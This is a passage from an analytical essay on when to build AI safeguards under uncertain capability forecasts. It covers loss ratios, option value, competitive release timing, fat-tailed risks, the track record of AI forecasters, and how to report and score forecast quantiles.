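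The difference of 6 units between waiting with tests and waiting without them is the "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. A team that built its ratio from average harms should add this value to the harm it assigns to lateness.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that the original result assumes the information arrives whether or not anyone acts. Some information about AI arrives only if someone acts. For example, a developer may find out how often a filter blocks honest chemists, or which tricks people use against it, only after putting the system into use. In such cases, a limited release can be worth more than a longer wait.

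### When early action is the harder thing to undo

Precautions can also be hard to reverse. Governments rarely repeal regulations, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options*, so a rule aimed at the wrong capability may last for years. Money spent on specialised equipment cannot be recovered if the equipment proves useless. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that someone who delays may miss the period when an action would have worked.

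Halting AI development carries larger risks of this kind. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse a later one that they needed. Development could move to less careful developers or, if the pause exempted national security, to the military. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI made a dangerous jump when it ended. A pause meant to be short could also become permanent.

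For a filter, irreversibility mostly adds to the harm from acting too late. For a law or a halt, it also adds to the harm from acting too early, so the ratio between the two could move either way. A team can limit the harm from acting too early by choosing measures it can lift and setting a date to review them. It should also account for the trust it may lose if a warning proves false.

### Who pays for each error

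A developer that considers only its own losses will use a lower ratio of late cost to early cost. Most victims of an attack would be outsiders, and courts might never make the company compensate them. If the company bears all of the early cost but only a tenth of the late cost, or $40 million a month, its ratio is 1.9 to 1. Its best planning date then moves from month 7.6 to month 18, and the chance of being late rises from 5% to 34%.

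The company saves about $100 million on average by choosing the later date, but society as a whole, including the company, loses about $620 million. This can happen without the company being careless or having a different forecast.

The early cost can also differ. Some of the cost of blocked work falls on users, so a company that bears only half of the $21 million would have a ratio of 3.8 to 1 and plan for month 13.6. If a company instead bore the full $21 million and also lost $19 million a month in sales to competitors because of strict safeguards, its early cost would be $40 million. The ratio would then be 1 to 1, and the company would plan for the median, month 24.

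*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models how competition affects release dates. Two developers each have a system that becomes better and safer the longer they work on it. The one that releases first gets a larger share of the market, 70% in the worked example. Each therefore wants to release just before the other, which pushes both towards earlier dates until releasing first is worth no more than releasing second. They both release at time 0.38 on the model's arbitrary scale, while the best date for society is 2.64. Since they release together, they split the market equally, and neither gains any share by releasing early.

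A tax equal to the harm delays release only to 0.78, but it closes 54% of the gap in welfare because the first extra development prevents the most harm. A minimum safety standard can achieve the best release date because it stops both developers from releasing early. A compulsory waiting period makes things worse if developers must freeze their systems when they announce them, because they announce sooner and release a less finished product. Adding competitors also brings release forward.

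In Qi's model, further development always reduces harm, but in reality it may create a dangerous capability. The model is therefore a better guide to how long developers will spend on safeguards than to how capable they should let their systems become.

A tax has the same limit in the example. If the company had to pay the full $400 million for each late month but still lost $19 million in sales for each early one, its ratio would be 10 to 1. It would plan for month 9.4, which is much closer to month 7.6 but still later. A rule that bound every competitor would remove the lost sales too.

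*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* argues that regulators should ideally decide how much risk is acceptable, because people outside AI companies bear much of the harm. It also warns that companies have a reason to give low risk estimates when high ones would restrict them. One remedy it suggests is having different assessors each estimate a single step of an attack, so that none of them can control the overall estimate.

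### Is preparation cheap?

People who favour early safeguards often argue that the burden of preparing is small compared with the harm of a disaster. *The Hidden Asymmetry in Personal Preparedness*, a forum post about individuals rather than AI developers, gives the example of Ukrainian men of draft age in 2022. They could leave the country before Russia's full-scale invasion, but martial law then prevented them from leaving.

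The argument works best for safeguards that a developer builds but leaves switched off, since these don't block anyone. If keeping them tested and up to date cost $3 million a month, the ratio in the example would be above 130 to 1. But the developer would have to notice the crossing in time to switch them on.

It works less well for a halt to AI development, which could delay large benefits. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, many from conditions that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, might cure. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If launching it carries a chance x of killing everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

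(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching, so it is little help in judging a delay of a few months. At the present rate, about 31 million people die every six months, or 0.4% of everyone alive. Even if superintelligence would have saved all of them, a six-month delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of universal death by more than 0.4 percentage points. In Bostrom's own models of timing, it is often best to pause for months or a few years once the system exists, because researchers can then study the actual system and make it safer quickly.

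His calculation counts only people who are already alive. Someone who also gives weight to future generations will accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction. Even among the living, delay harms some people more than others, since an old or seriously ill person may not survive a delay that would make little difference to a healthy 20-year-old.

Even if being late does so much harm, preparing for the scenarios in which AI advances fastest may not do the most good. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The risk of AI taking control is higher in the earliest scenario and fewer people are working on it, but there is also less time to train researchers, start projects and spend money well. Forethought also estimates that a future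 without such a takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, so reducing the risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Researchers who can start now may well manage that larger reduction, while funders may do more good in the later scenario.

A team planning safeguards should count only the harm that its work would prevent. The $400 million figure is based on safeguards that stop 80% of attacks. If a rushed version would stop only 20%, each month without it costs $100 million, and the ratio falls from 19 to about 5.

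In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the chance of AI causing human extinction from past cases, because none resemble it, or from theory, because no good theory exists. That leaves personal judgment, which varies enormously. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the expert forecasters gave a figure at least 100 times lower.

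A good track record doesn't show whose forecasts to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a perfect forecaster. They conclude that governments shouldn't impose costly restrictions based on such estimates, although they accept that companies may find the estimates helpful.

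Their argument is about extinction, and it applies less strongly to cyberattack, for which there are data. But a 100-fold range of ratios centred on 19 runs from 1.9 to 190, which moves the planning date from month 18 to month 4. Any planning date implies a ratio, even if the team never chose one. A team that plans for month 12 is acting as if being late were 5.2 times as bad as being early.

### When the loss looks infinite

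If the worst outcome is extinction, some people would call the loss infinite or effectively so. The cost ratio then grows without limit, and every precaution seems justified, however burdensome. Blaise Pascal argued similarly for religious belief in the seventeenth century, holding that even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009, writing about climate change, that the expected loss can be unlimited even if no single outcome is infinitely bad. This happens when the probability distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of a disaster falls too slowly as its size increases. Suppose the chance that an event kills more than x people is 1/x. Events that kill between 10 and 100 people then add about 2.3 to the expected number of deaths. Events that kill between 100 and 1,000 add the same amount, as does every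 further tenfold range, so the total grows without limit.

One reply is that real losses have a ceiling. No event can kill more than the roughly 8 billion people alive, which limits the expected loss to about 24 deaths, and a ceiling ten times higher would add only another 2.3. This reply is weaker if the tail is fatter. If the chance of more than x deaths fell as 1/√x, a ceiling ten times higher would roughly triple the expected loss, so people who disagreed about whether to count future generations would get very different answers.

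Even a finite loss can far outweigh the early cost. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each month is an expected loss of $80 billion a month. The ratio of that loss to an early cost of $21 million is about 3,800 to 1, which puts the planning date at month 2.1. The team should start immediately at any ratio above about 41, so a higher ratio can't make it start sooner, but it could justify much heavier safeguards.

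The team can decide how heavy the safeguards should be by pricing each measure separately. Suppose a simple filter costs $2 million a month and stops 60% of attacks, while the rest of the package costs $19 million a month and stops another 20%. A month without the filter costs $300 million, 150 times the filter's monthly cost, which gives a date of month 4.2. A month without the rest costs $100 million, only 5.3 times its monthly cost, which gives month 12, so the case for adding the filter early doesn't justify adding the rest as early.

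Regulators can also give large disasters extra weight without making it infinite. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* reports that the Dutch nuclear rule allows a yearly probability of one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people, but only one in a billion for an accident that kills 1,000. The larger accident kills 100 times as many people but must be 10,000 times less likely, so the rule gives each of its deaths 100 times as much weight.

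Infinite losses would also appear on both sides. Bostrom mentions that expected lifespan might be infinite with or without superintelligence if we count more exotic possibilities. A permanent ban could forfeit an infinitely good future. The ratio of losses would then be infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined and so doesn't give a date.

A team that can't settle on one ratio can test its plans against a range. The table gives the expected loss, in months of earliness, for the two ends of the 100-fold range:

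| Plan | Loss if the ratio is 1.9 | Loss if the ratio is 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Start now, ready in month 6 | 25 | 30 |
| Start in month 12, ready in month 18 | 19 | 412 |

If the low ratio is right, the loss from starting now is about a third larger than the loss from waiting, but if the high ratio is right, waiting leads to more than 13 times the loss of starting now. Of these two plans, starting now is better unless the team gives the high ratio less than about a 2% chance. This result depends on the safeguards having a fairly low monthly cost. A halt that prevented the same harm but cost 100 times as much each month would have ratios from 0.019 to 1.9, and even the highest ratio would put the start of the halt at month 18.

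## Checking the forecast before weighing the costs

Every planning date so far comes from a forecast with a median of 24 months. If the team's forecasters habitually predict that events will happen later than they do, the planning date of month 7.6 is wrong whatever the cost ratio. Before adjusting the date for costs, the team should therefore compare its forecasters' past predictions with the outcomes.

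### Bias and cost need separate corrections

A forecast is biased if it tends to miss in one direction. Removing the bias makes the forecast fit the evidence better, and later events will show whether the correction helped. A team that moves its planning date because being late is worse than being early improves its decision without changing its beliefs about when the crossing will happen. The date of the crossing will not show whether 19 was the right ratio between the harm of being late and the harm of being early.

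Suppose the team checks its old forecasts and finds that they put events 1.5 times too far off. Dividing every date in the present forecast by 1.5 moves the median from month 24 to month 16 and the 5% quantile from month 7.6 to about month 5. Because the lead time is 6 months, the team should have started almost a month ago, when it thought it still had seven weeks to decide. The chance that the crossing comes before month 6, the earliest the team can be ready, rises from 2.4% to 8%.

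If the corrected forecast is right, planning for month 7.6 leaves a 14% chance of being late. That would be the best choice only if being late were 6 times as bad as being early. Some members may still want to skip the correction because month 7.6 already looks very cautious.

Applying the discount twice misleads in the other direction. If the forecasters shorten their dates to correct for their record, and the planners then divide by 1.5 again for the same reason, the median falls below 11 months and the planning date falls to month 3.4. The correct forecast gives a 1.3% chance of a crossing before then, so the team is acting as if being late were about 75 times as bad as being early, though nobody on the team believes that. The team can't be ready by month 3.4 or by month 5, but the false date could lead it to fund a crash programme or impose harsher interim restrictions.

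The team also has to keep the corrections separate when it scores its past forecasts. At a loss ratio of 19 to 1, the crossing should come after the planning date 19 times out of 20. Someone who scores planning dates as if they were forecasts will find nearly all of them too early and may move the next one later, removing the caution the team added on purpose. The team should instead score its median and other quantiles.

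### How forecasters have done since 2025

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. In October, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. Advances they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

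Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year in combined revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026.

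Todd, who was more bullish than most, scored himself too. In August 2025 he predicted that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% by September 2026, so he had allowed more than four years for progress that took about 13 months. He had assumed a rate between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and had overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and his forecasts improved. A team that adjusted his latest forecasts for his 2025 record would be correcting the same mistakes twice.

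Scoring forecasts before their target dates can exaggerate how much they underestimated AI progress. If AI surpasses a December forecast in July, the forecast counts as a miss immediately, but a forecast that was too high counts as a miss only once December has passed. If an unbiased forecaster makes many forecasts like the one in the example, about a third of the events will have happened after 18 months, typically around month 11 and all before the forecast median. Someone who scored only those events would conclude that the forecasts were 2.1 times too long. Todd also includes forecasts that are still on track, though, and this effect can't explain his largest misses. For instance, he predicted a score of 23% on a programming benchmark for the end of 2026, and models scored 53% a year earlier.

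Forecasters can also have outdated information about current capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey, run from April 20 to May 11, 2026, in which participants forecast METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That model dated from April, so part of the error came from an outdated starting point.

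The record for 2025 is more mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, scored 421 people who had made forecasts for the end of that year, many of them early in careers in AI and most of them expecting rapid progress:

| Subject of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended AI research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
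| Cybench, hacking competition problems | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI raises its chemical and biological risk level to "High" | 30% chance | It did |

The benchmark forecasts were furthest off on cyberattacks, one of the areas where safeguards matter most. Epoch AI suspects that many forecasters did not extend the existing trend and expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

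Superforecasters were already underestimating AI progress in 2022. In the tournament that year that produced the extinction estimates, they gave the actual outcomes of four AI questions an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% from experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

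The bias can change direction, though. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. A team that permanently adjusted its forecasts based on that result would have moved its predicted dates later just as progress sped up.

### Predictions that ran ahead of events

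*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%. A team that had taken its dates from the scenario should therefore have multiplied the waiting times by about 1.3, rather than shortening them because "everyone underestimates AI".

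Part of this overshoot comes from reading the scenario as a median forecast. Todd points out that it showed its writers' most likely course of events, and that their median was later. In the example, the most likely month is 14.7, but there is a 76% chance that the crossing comes after it, so scoring the mode as a median would usually make even a good forecaster look too early.

Confident public predictions have done worse. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five of them, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true on time. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that radiology would end as a human job and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its score doesn't show how accurate forecasts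 are in general. But it shows why a team should not correct a company leader's prediction and a superforecaster's by the same factor, or even in the same direction.

### From a benchmark to a dangerous capability

In biology, forecasters predicted AI's success on a written test far too late and its effects in the laboratory too early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters. Most thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists at solving laboratory problems on paper until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The median expert had said such a result would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

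That summer, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI helped novices with laboratory tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The 153 participants had eight weeks and could use either the internet alone or the internet plus AI models, some of which ran without their biological safeguards. All three core tasks were completed by 5.2% of participants with AI and 6.6% of those without. These percentages represent about four and five people, too few to rule out a modest benefit from AI.

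Before the trial's results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what it would find (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would succeed. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off at 40%, and superforecasters were closest at 16%. No single bias factor could have corrected both forecasts, since dividing waiting times by 1.5 would have improved the one about the test but worsened the one about the laboratory.

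Forecasting a crossing date from a benchmark takes four steps, each of which depends on an assumption that could be wrong. Forecasters extend the trend in scores, choose the score at which a model would have the dangerous ability, allow for the difference between tests and real conditions, and match the result to the threshold's wording.

The trend and the required score can be put into a formula. If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, then

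months to go = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a more elaborate version of this formula to forecast when AI will be able to take over coding. In early 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one. Starting from 3.1 hours and counting 2,000 working hours to a year, the simple formula gives 60 months with his old figures and 37 with the new ones. Changing only the doubling time gives 44 months, and changing only the required horizon gives 51. Better data can settle the doubling time, but the required horizon is a judgment. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute because experts disagree so much about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. For biological weapons,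 there is no agreed required score.

Extrapolating from test results to real conditions assumes that people can make full use of a model's abilities. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that on biology problems done at a computer, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to notice when an experiment is going wrong.

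Tests can miss abilities, too. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one kind of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% at the first attempt. A poor result is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Barnett and Thiergart also argue against assuming that easier, related abilities will appear before the dangerous one, because a single improvement could bring both at once.

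The last source of error is the wording of the threshold. The 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's review were predicting whether OpenAI would raise its risk level, which it might not do when a model crosses the threshold. A team that uses a record of announcements to correct its forecast of crossings is correcting for errors in predicting a different event.

Relying too heavily on one disappointing trial would also be a mistake. After seeing the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected a success rate of 7% if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. That is a very slow rise given how fast these models improve, and it may be another underestimate.

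### Forecasts made by AI models

Surveys take weeks, and the Mythos Preview result shows how quickly they can go out of date. In September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a faster alternative, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). Four leading AI models each search the web and give probabilities with their reasons, and AIRO reports the median. The models repeat this every week (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026).

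On September 10 the four models forecast a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050. Their individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Human experts had given a 2% chance on a similar question.

AIRO also estimates how the risk depends on the speed of progress. Each model forecasts the top score in six months' time on an index that combines many benchmarks. It then forecasts the risk again, assuming faster or slower progress than it predicted. Given a score at the 75th percentile of the models' own forecasts, the estimated risk by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, to roughly 0.67%.

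Planners can check such estimates for consistency, because the overall risk has to equal the average risk across all speeds of progress. If the risk were 1.42 times the overall risk throughout the faster half of scenarios, it would have to average 0.58 times the overall risk in the slower half. A forecaster who raises the risk for fast progress without lowering it for slow progress has made an arithmetic mistake.

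AIRO's probabilities can't replace the team's forecast because they are for disasters, not for the dates when AI will cross capability thresholds. They also reflect whatever safeguards the models predict companies will build. A developer that decided against safeguards because AIRO's risk estimate was low would remove one of the reasons it was low.

How far to trust AI forecasters is still disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a model matched superforecasters on its ForecastBench test in July 2026. Good Judgment, the company that organises the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the test compares models that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. A live contest on Metaculus largely answers this objection. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question,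 a gap that chance could easily explain.

That contest used ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts among the kinds on which AI's skill is still unknown. They are hard to score because only one of the conditions comes true. A team could use AI models to update its forecast weekly and to search for early scenarios it has missed, but it has less reason to rely on the models' figure of 1.42.

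### Building the early tail

When preparing too late is much worse than preparing too early, the planning date depends on the early tail of the forecast. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that most people make the tails too thin. He is writing about transformative AI, meaning AI that doubles the rate of technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. Informed people disagree widely about when it will come, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of them are wrong.

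Many experts' own forecasts are also broad. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI very soon, but he puts only a 27% chance on AI matching top human experts by 2028, the year he considers most likely. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

A critic could reply that experts with a poor record deserve less weight. Todd's scoring supports this for forecasts about the next few years, but less so for later dates, because participants' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk.

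A team can broaden its forecast by mixing models. Suppose extending benchmark trends gives a median of 12 months, a model based on laboratory trials gives 48, and the team finds them equally credible. Averaging the two dates gives month 30 and hides the early scenario. Instead, for each month, the team should average the two models' probabilities that the threshold will have been crossed by then. If both models have a spread of 0.7, the mixture has a median of 24 months, as in the original forecast, but its 5% quantile is 4.9 months.

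Both models might also share a mistake, such as a wrong idea of what the threshold requires. The team can allow for this by widening them. If it thinks the shared error has a spread of 0.5, the total spread is √(0.7² + 0.5²), or about 0.86. All the forecasts in this table have the same median, month 24:

| Forecast | 5% quantile (month) | Chance of a crossing before month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, spread 0.7 | 7.6 | 2.4% |
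| Widened to 0.86 | 5.8 | 5% |
| Mixture of the two models | 4.9 | 8% |
| Mixture, with both models widened | 3.9 | 11% |
| As broad in proportion as Ord's, spread 1.37 | 2.5 | 16% |

Ord writes about something vaguer and further off than a single capability threshold, so the spread in the last row is probably too wide for this example. The row still shows how much of the team's apparent safety comes from the assumed spread.

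Past surprises can help the team choose between the rows. Suppose it finds 20 old forecasts, and 4 of the events came before the 5% quantile, where it should have expected one. If the forecasts had been sound and independent, the chance of four or more early events would have been 1.6%. The forecasts may have been biased, with predicted waits about 1.75 times too long, and correcting for that would bring the 5% quantile forward to month 4.3. Or they may have been centred correctly but far too narrow, with a true spread of about 1.37, and correcting for that would bring the quantile forward to month 2.5.

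The rest of the record can distinguish between these explanations. If the forecasts were biased, about 16 of the 20 events should have come before the median. If they were only too narrow, about 10 should have, and some of the others should have come surprisingly late. But twenty forecasts from the same two years are weaker evidence than twenty independent ones, because one unexpected jump in AI progress can make many of them wrong at once.

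A team can also test its spread against the worst surprise it knows of. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median estimate of about 30 years for AI to solve a problem of a kind that it seems to have solved in 21 months. A forecaster who used that median with a spread of 0.7 would have given a solution that early a chance of about one in 40,000. With a spread of 1.37, the chance would have been about 2%. One case picked for being extreme can't determine the right spread, but it is a good reason to distrust a forecast that gives such events almost no chance.

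The evidence has to determine how much probability the forecast gives to early dates. Ord recommends that governments and academics hedge by giving early scenarios more effort than their probability alone would justify, but he worries that some people who already work on AI risk have gone past hedging and are betting on an early date. In the example, the 19-to-1 ratio already accounts for the danger of being late, so if the team also raises the probability of early dates because it fears being late, it counts that danger twice.

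## Reporting the forecast without hiding the caution in it

After checking their record and building the early tail, forecasters must decide what to report to the people who will act on the forecast. They could publish a central estimate, which is month 24 in the example, or the shaded date of month 7.6, which already allows for the harm of being late. They could also publish the whole distribution and let each reader choose a date. Philosophers debated a general form of this choice in the 1950s, and statisticians have since worked out when a single published number is meaningful.

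### Should forecasters weigh the cost of being wrong?

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgments. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

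By this argument, a forecaster who tells the safety team "you have at least a year" has made a value judgment. The statement has an 84% chance of being true, and whether that is enough depends on what the team would do with the year. Following a customary probability level still involves a value judgment. Scientists often use a 5% significance level, but Rudner quotes a remark from a statistics textbook that there is "nothing sacred" about it. A team that plans for the 5% quantile only because 5% is customary has adopted a loss ratio of 19 to 1 without discussing it.

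Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires value judgments, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. The hypothesis doesn't determine who will use the vaccine, so a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong answer. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't solve this, because that standard is too strict for anyone with less at stake. Jeffrey's solution is to give both users the probability and let them decide.

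Forecasts of crossing dates have the same problem. Suppose a company that tests AI models also reads the safety team's forecast, to decide when to have biologists on its staff. A month of idle biologists costs it as much as a month of emergency contractors, so its ratio is 1 to 1. The table gives each reader's expected loss, in months of earliness, from following a single published date:

| Published date | Testing company (1 to 1) | Safety team (19 to 1) |
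|---|---|---|
| Month 7.6 | 23.2 | 24.8 |
| Month 14 | 18.5 | 35.0 |
| Month 24 | 15.8 | 98.3 |

The shaded date suits the safety team but raises the testing company's loss by almost half. A compromise date of month 14 gives each of them a higher loss than its own best date.

The testing company couldn't recover the median from the shaded date either, even if it knew the 19-to-1 ratio, because it would also need to know the spread. A 5% quantile at month 7.6 implies a median of month 17 if the spread is 0.5, and month 33 if the spread is 0.9.

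Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report only probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting this hypothesis also requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept that hypothesis either, but he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. He also suspected that choosing the rule that turns evidence into probabilities might raise the same difficulty.

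The safety team's forecasters have to choose between a lognormal curve and one with heavier tails, and past data can't show which is right. At a ratio of 99 to 1, choosing the heavier tails moves the planning date from month 4.7 to month 3.3. A forecaster who picks them because missing an early crossing would be worse has let the consequences of error influence the probabilities.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. She does so partly by generalising his assumption about the form scientists must use to communicate their results. For instance, if an agency wants the risk rated "low", "medium" or "high", an adviser whose beliefs fall between two ratings has to round up or down, and one mistake may be worse than the other.

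These arguments don't justify adjusting a forecast date out of caution without saying so. Rudner himself wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgments they make. Forecasters can largely satisfy both Rudner and Jeffrey by publishing the distribution, as Jeffrey recommends, and listing the modelling choices the evidence left open, with the effect of each on the early quantiles.

### Why a single number needs an instruction

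Many readers will still want one date. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that nobody can properly judge a single-number forecast unless the forecaster knew in advance how it would be scored or which feature of the distribution to report, such as the mean or the 5% quantile.

Gneiting demonstrates this with a simulated asset whose daily value is usually small but occasionally jumps. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and always forecasts the true mean. A "pessimist" forecasts 0.05 every day, and an "optimist" forecasts 5. Over 100,000 days, the pessimist scored best despite ignoring all the evidence, with an average error of 0.96 to the statistician's 0.97. When Gneiting divided each error by the forecast, the optimist scored best.

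The statistician lost because she reported the mean, while reporting the median minimizes the average size of the error. The median here is less than half the mean. A fourth forecaster, who had the same knowledge but chose the best number for each score, had an average error of 0.86 and beat the optimist too.

The same thing can happen with crossing dates. Gneiting's formulas give four different best answers for a forecaster who believes the example's distribution:

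| How the forecaster is scored | Best date to report (month) |
|---|---|
| Error divided by the actual waiting time | 14.7 |
| Size of the error | 24.0 |
| Square of the error | 30.7 |
| Error divided by the forecast waiting time | 39.2 |

The first of these scores is the ordinary percentage error. Between 44% and 52% of respondents used it in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists. It favours early dates because a 10-month error counts for much more if the crossing came in month 5 than if it came in month 50. A company that scored its forecasters this way would receive dates about nine months earlier than the median, even though nobody had decided to be cautious.

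Gneiting quotes the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who warn that if forecasters aren't told which quantity to report, some may report means, others medians or modes, and others quantiles that reflect unequal losses. Averaging such answers mixes different quantities.

### How readers mistook the date in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) called its scenario a "best guess", and many readers could reasonably have taken 2027 for a median. The writers added a note only in November 2025, more than seven months after publication, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year.

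If planners mistook the example's most likely date, month 14.7, for the median and kept the spread of 0.7, they would put the 5% quantile at month 4.6 instead of month 7.6 and conclude that they should have started building safeguards more than a month ago. Readers who make this mistake may also trust the next forecast less when the most likely date passes without a crossing, as it usually will.

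The most likely date is also hard to score. According to *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017), the mode, or most likely value, is not "elicitable", meaning that no scoring method reliably makes it the best answer. A judge could instead count a forecast as correct if it falls within a set number of months of the crossing, but the best answer then depends on that number. The forecaster in the example should say month 16 if the judge allows 6 months either way, and month 19 if the judge allows 12. Medians and other quantiles don't have this problem.

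If forecasters publish a shaded date without labeling it, planners can make an even larger error by shading it again. A planner who mistook month 7.6 for the median and applied the 19-to-1 ratio again would get month 2.4. The chance of a crossing before then is about 0.05%, so the plan would make sense only if being late were about 2,000 times as bad as being early.

### Scoring a quantile

The two-slope loss can also serve as a score for quantiles. For the quantile at level α, with r for the reported date and T for the crossing date, the score is

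- (1 − α) × (r − T) if the crossing comes before the reported date
- α × (T − r) if it comes after

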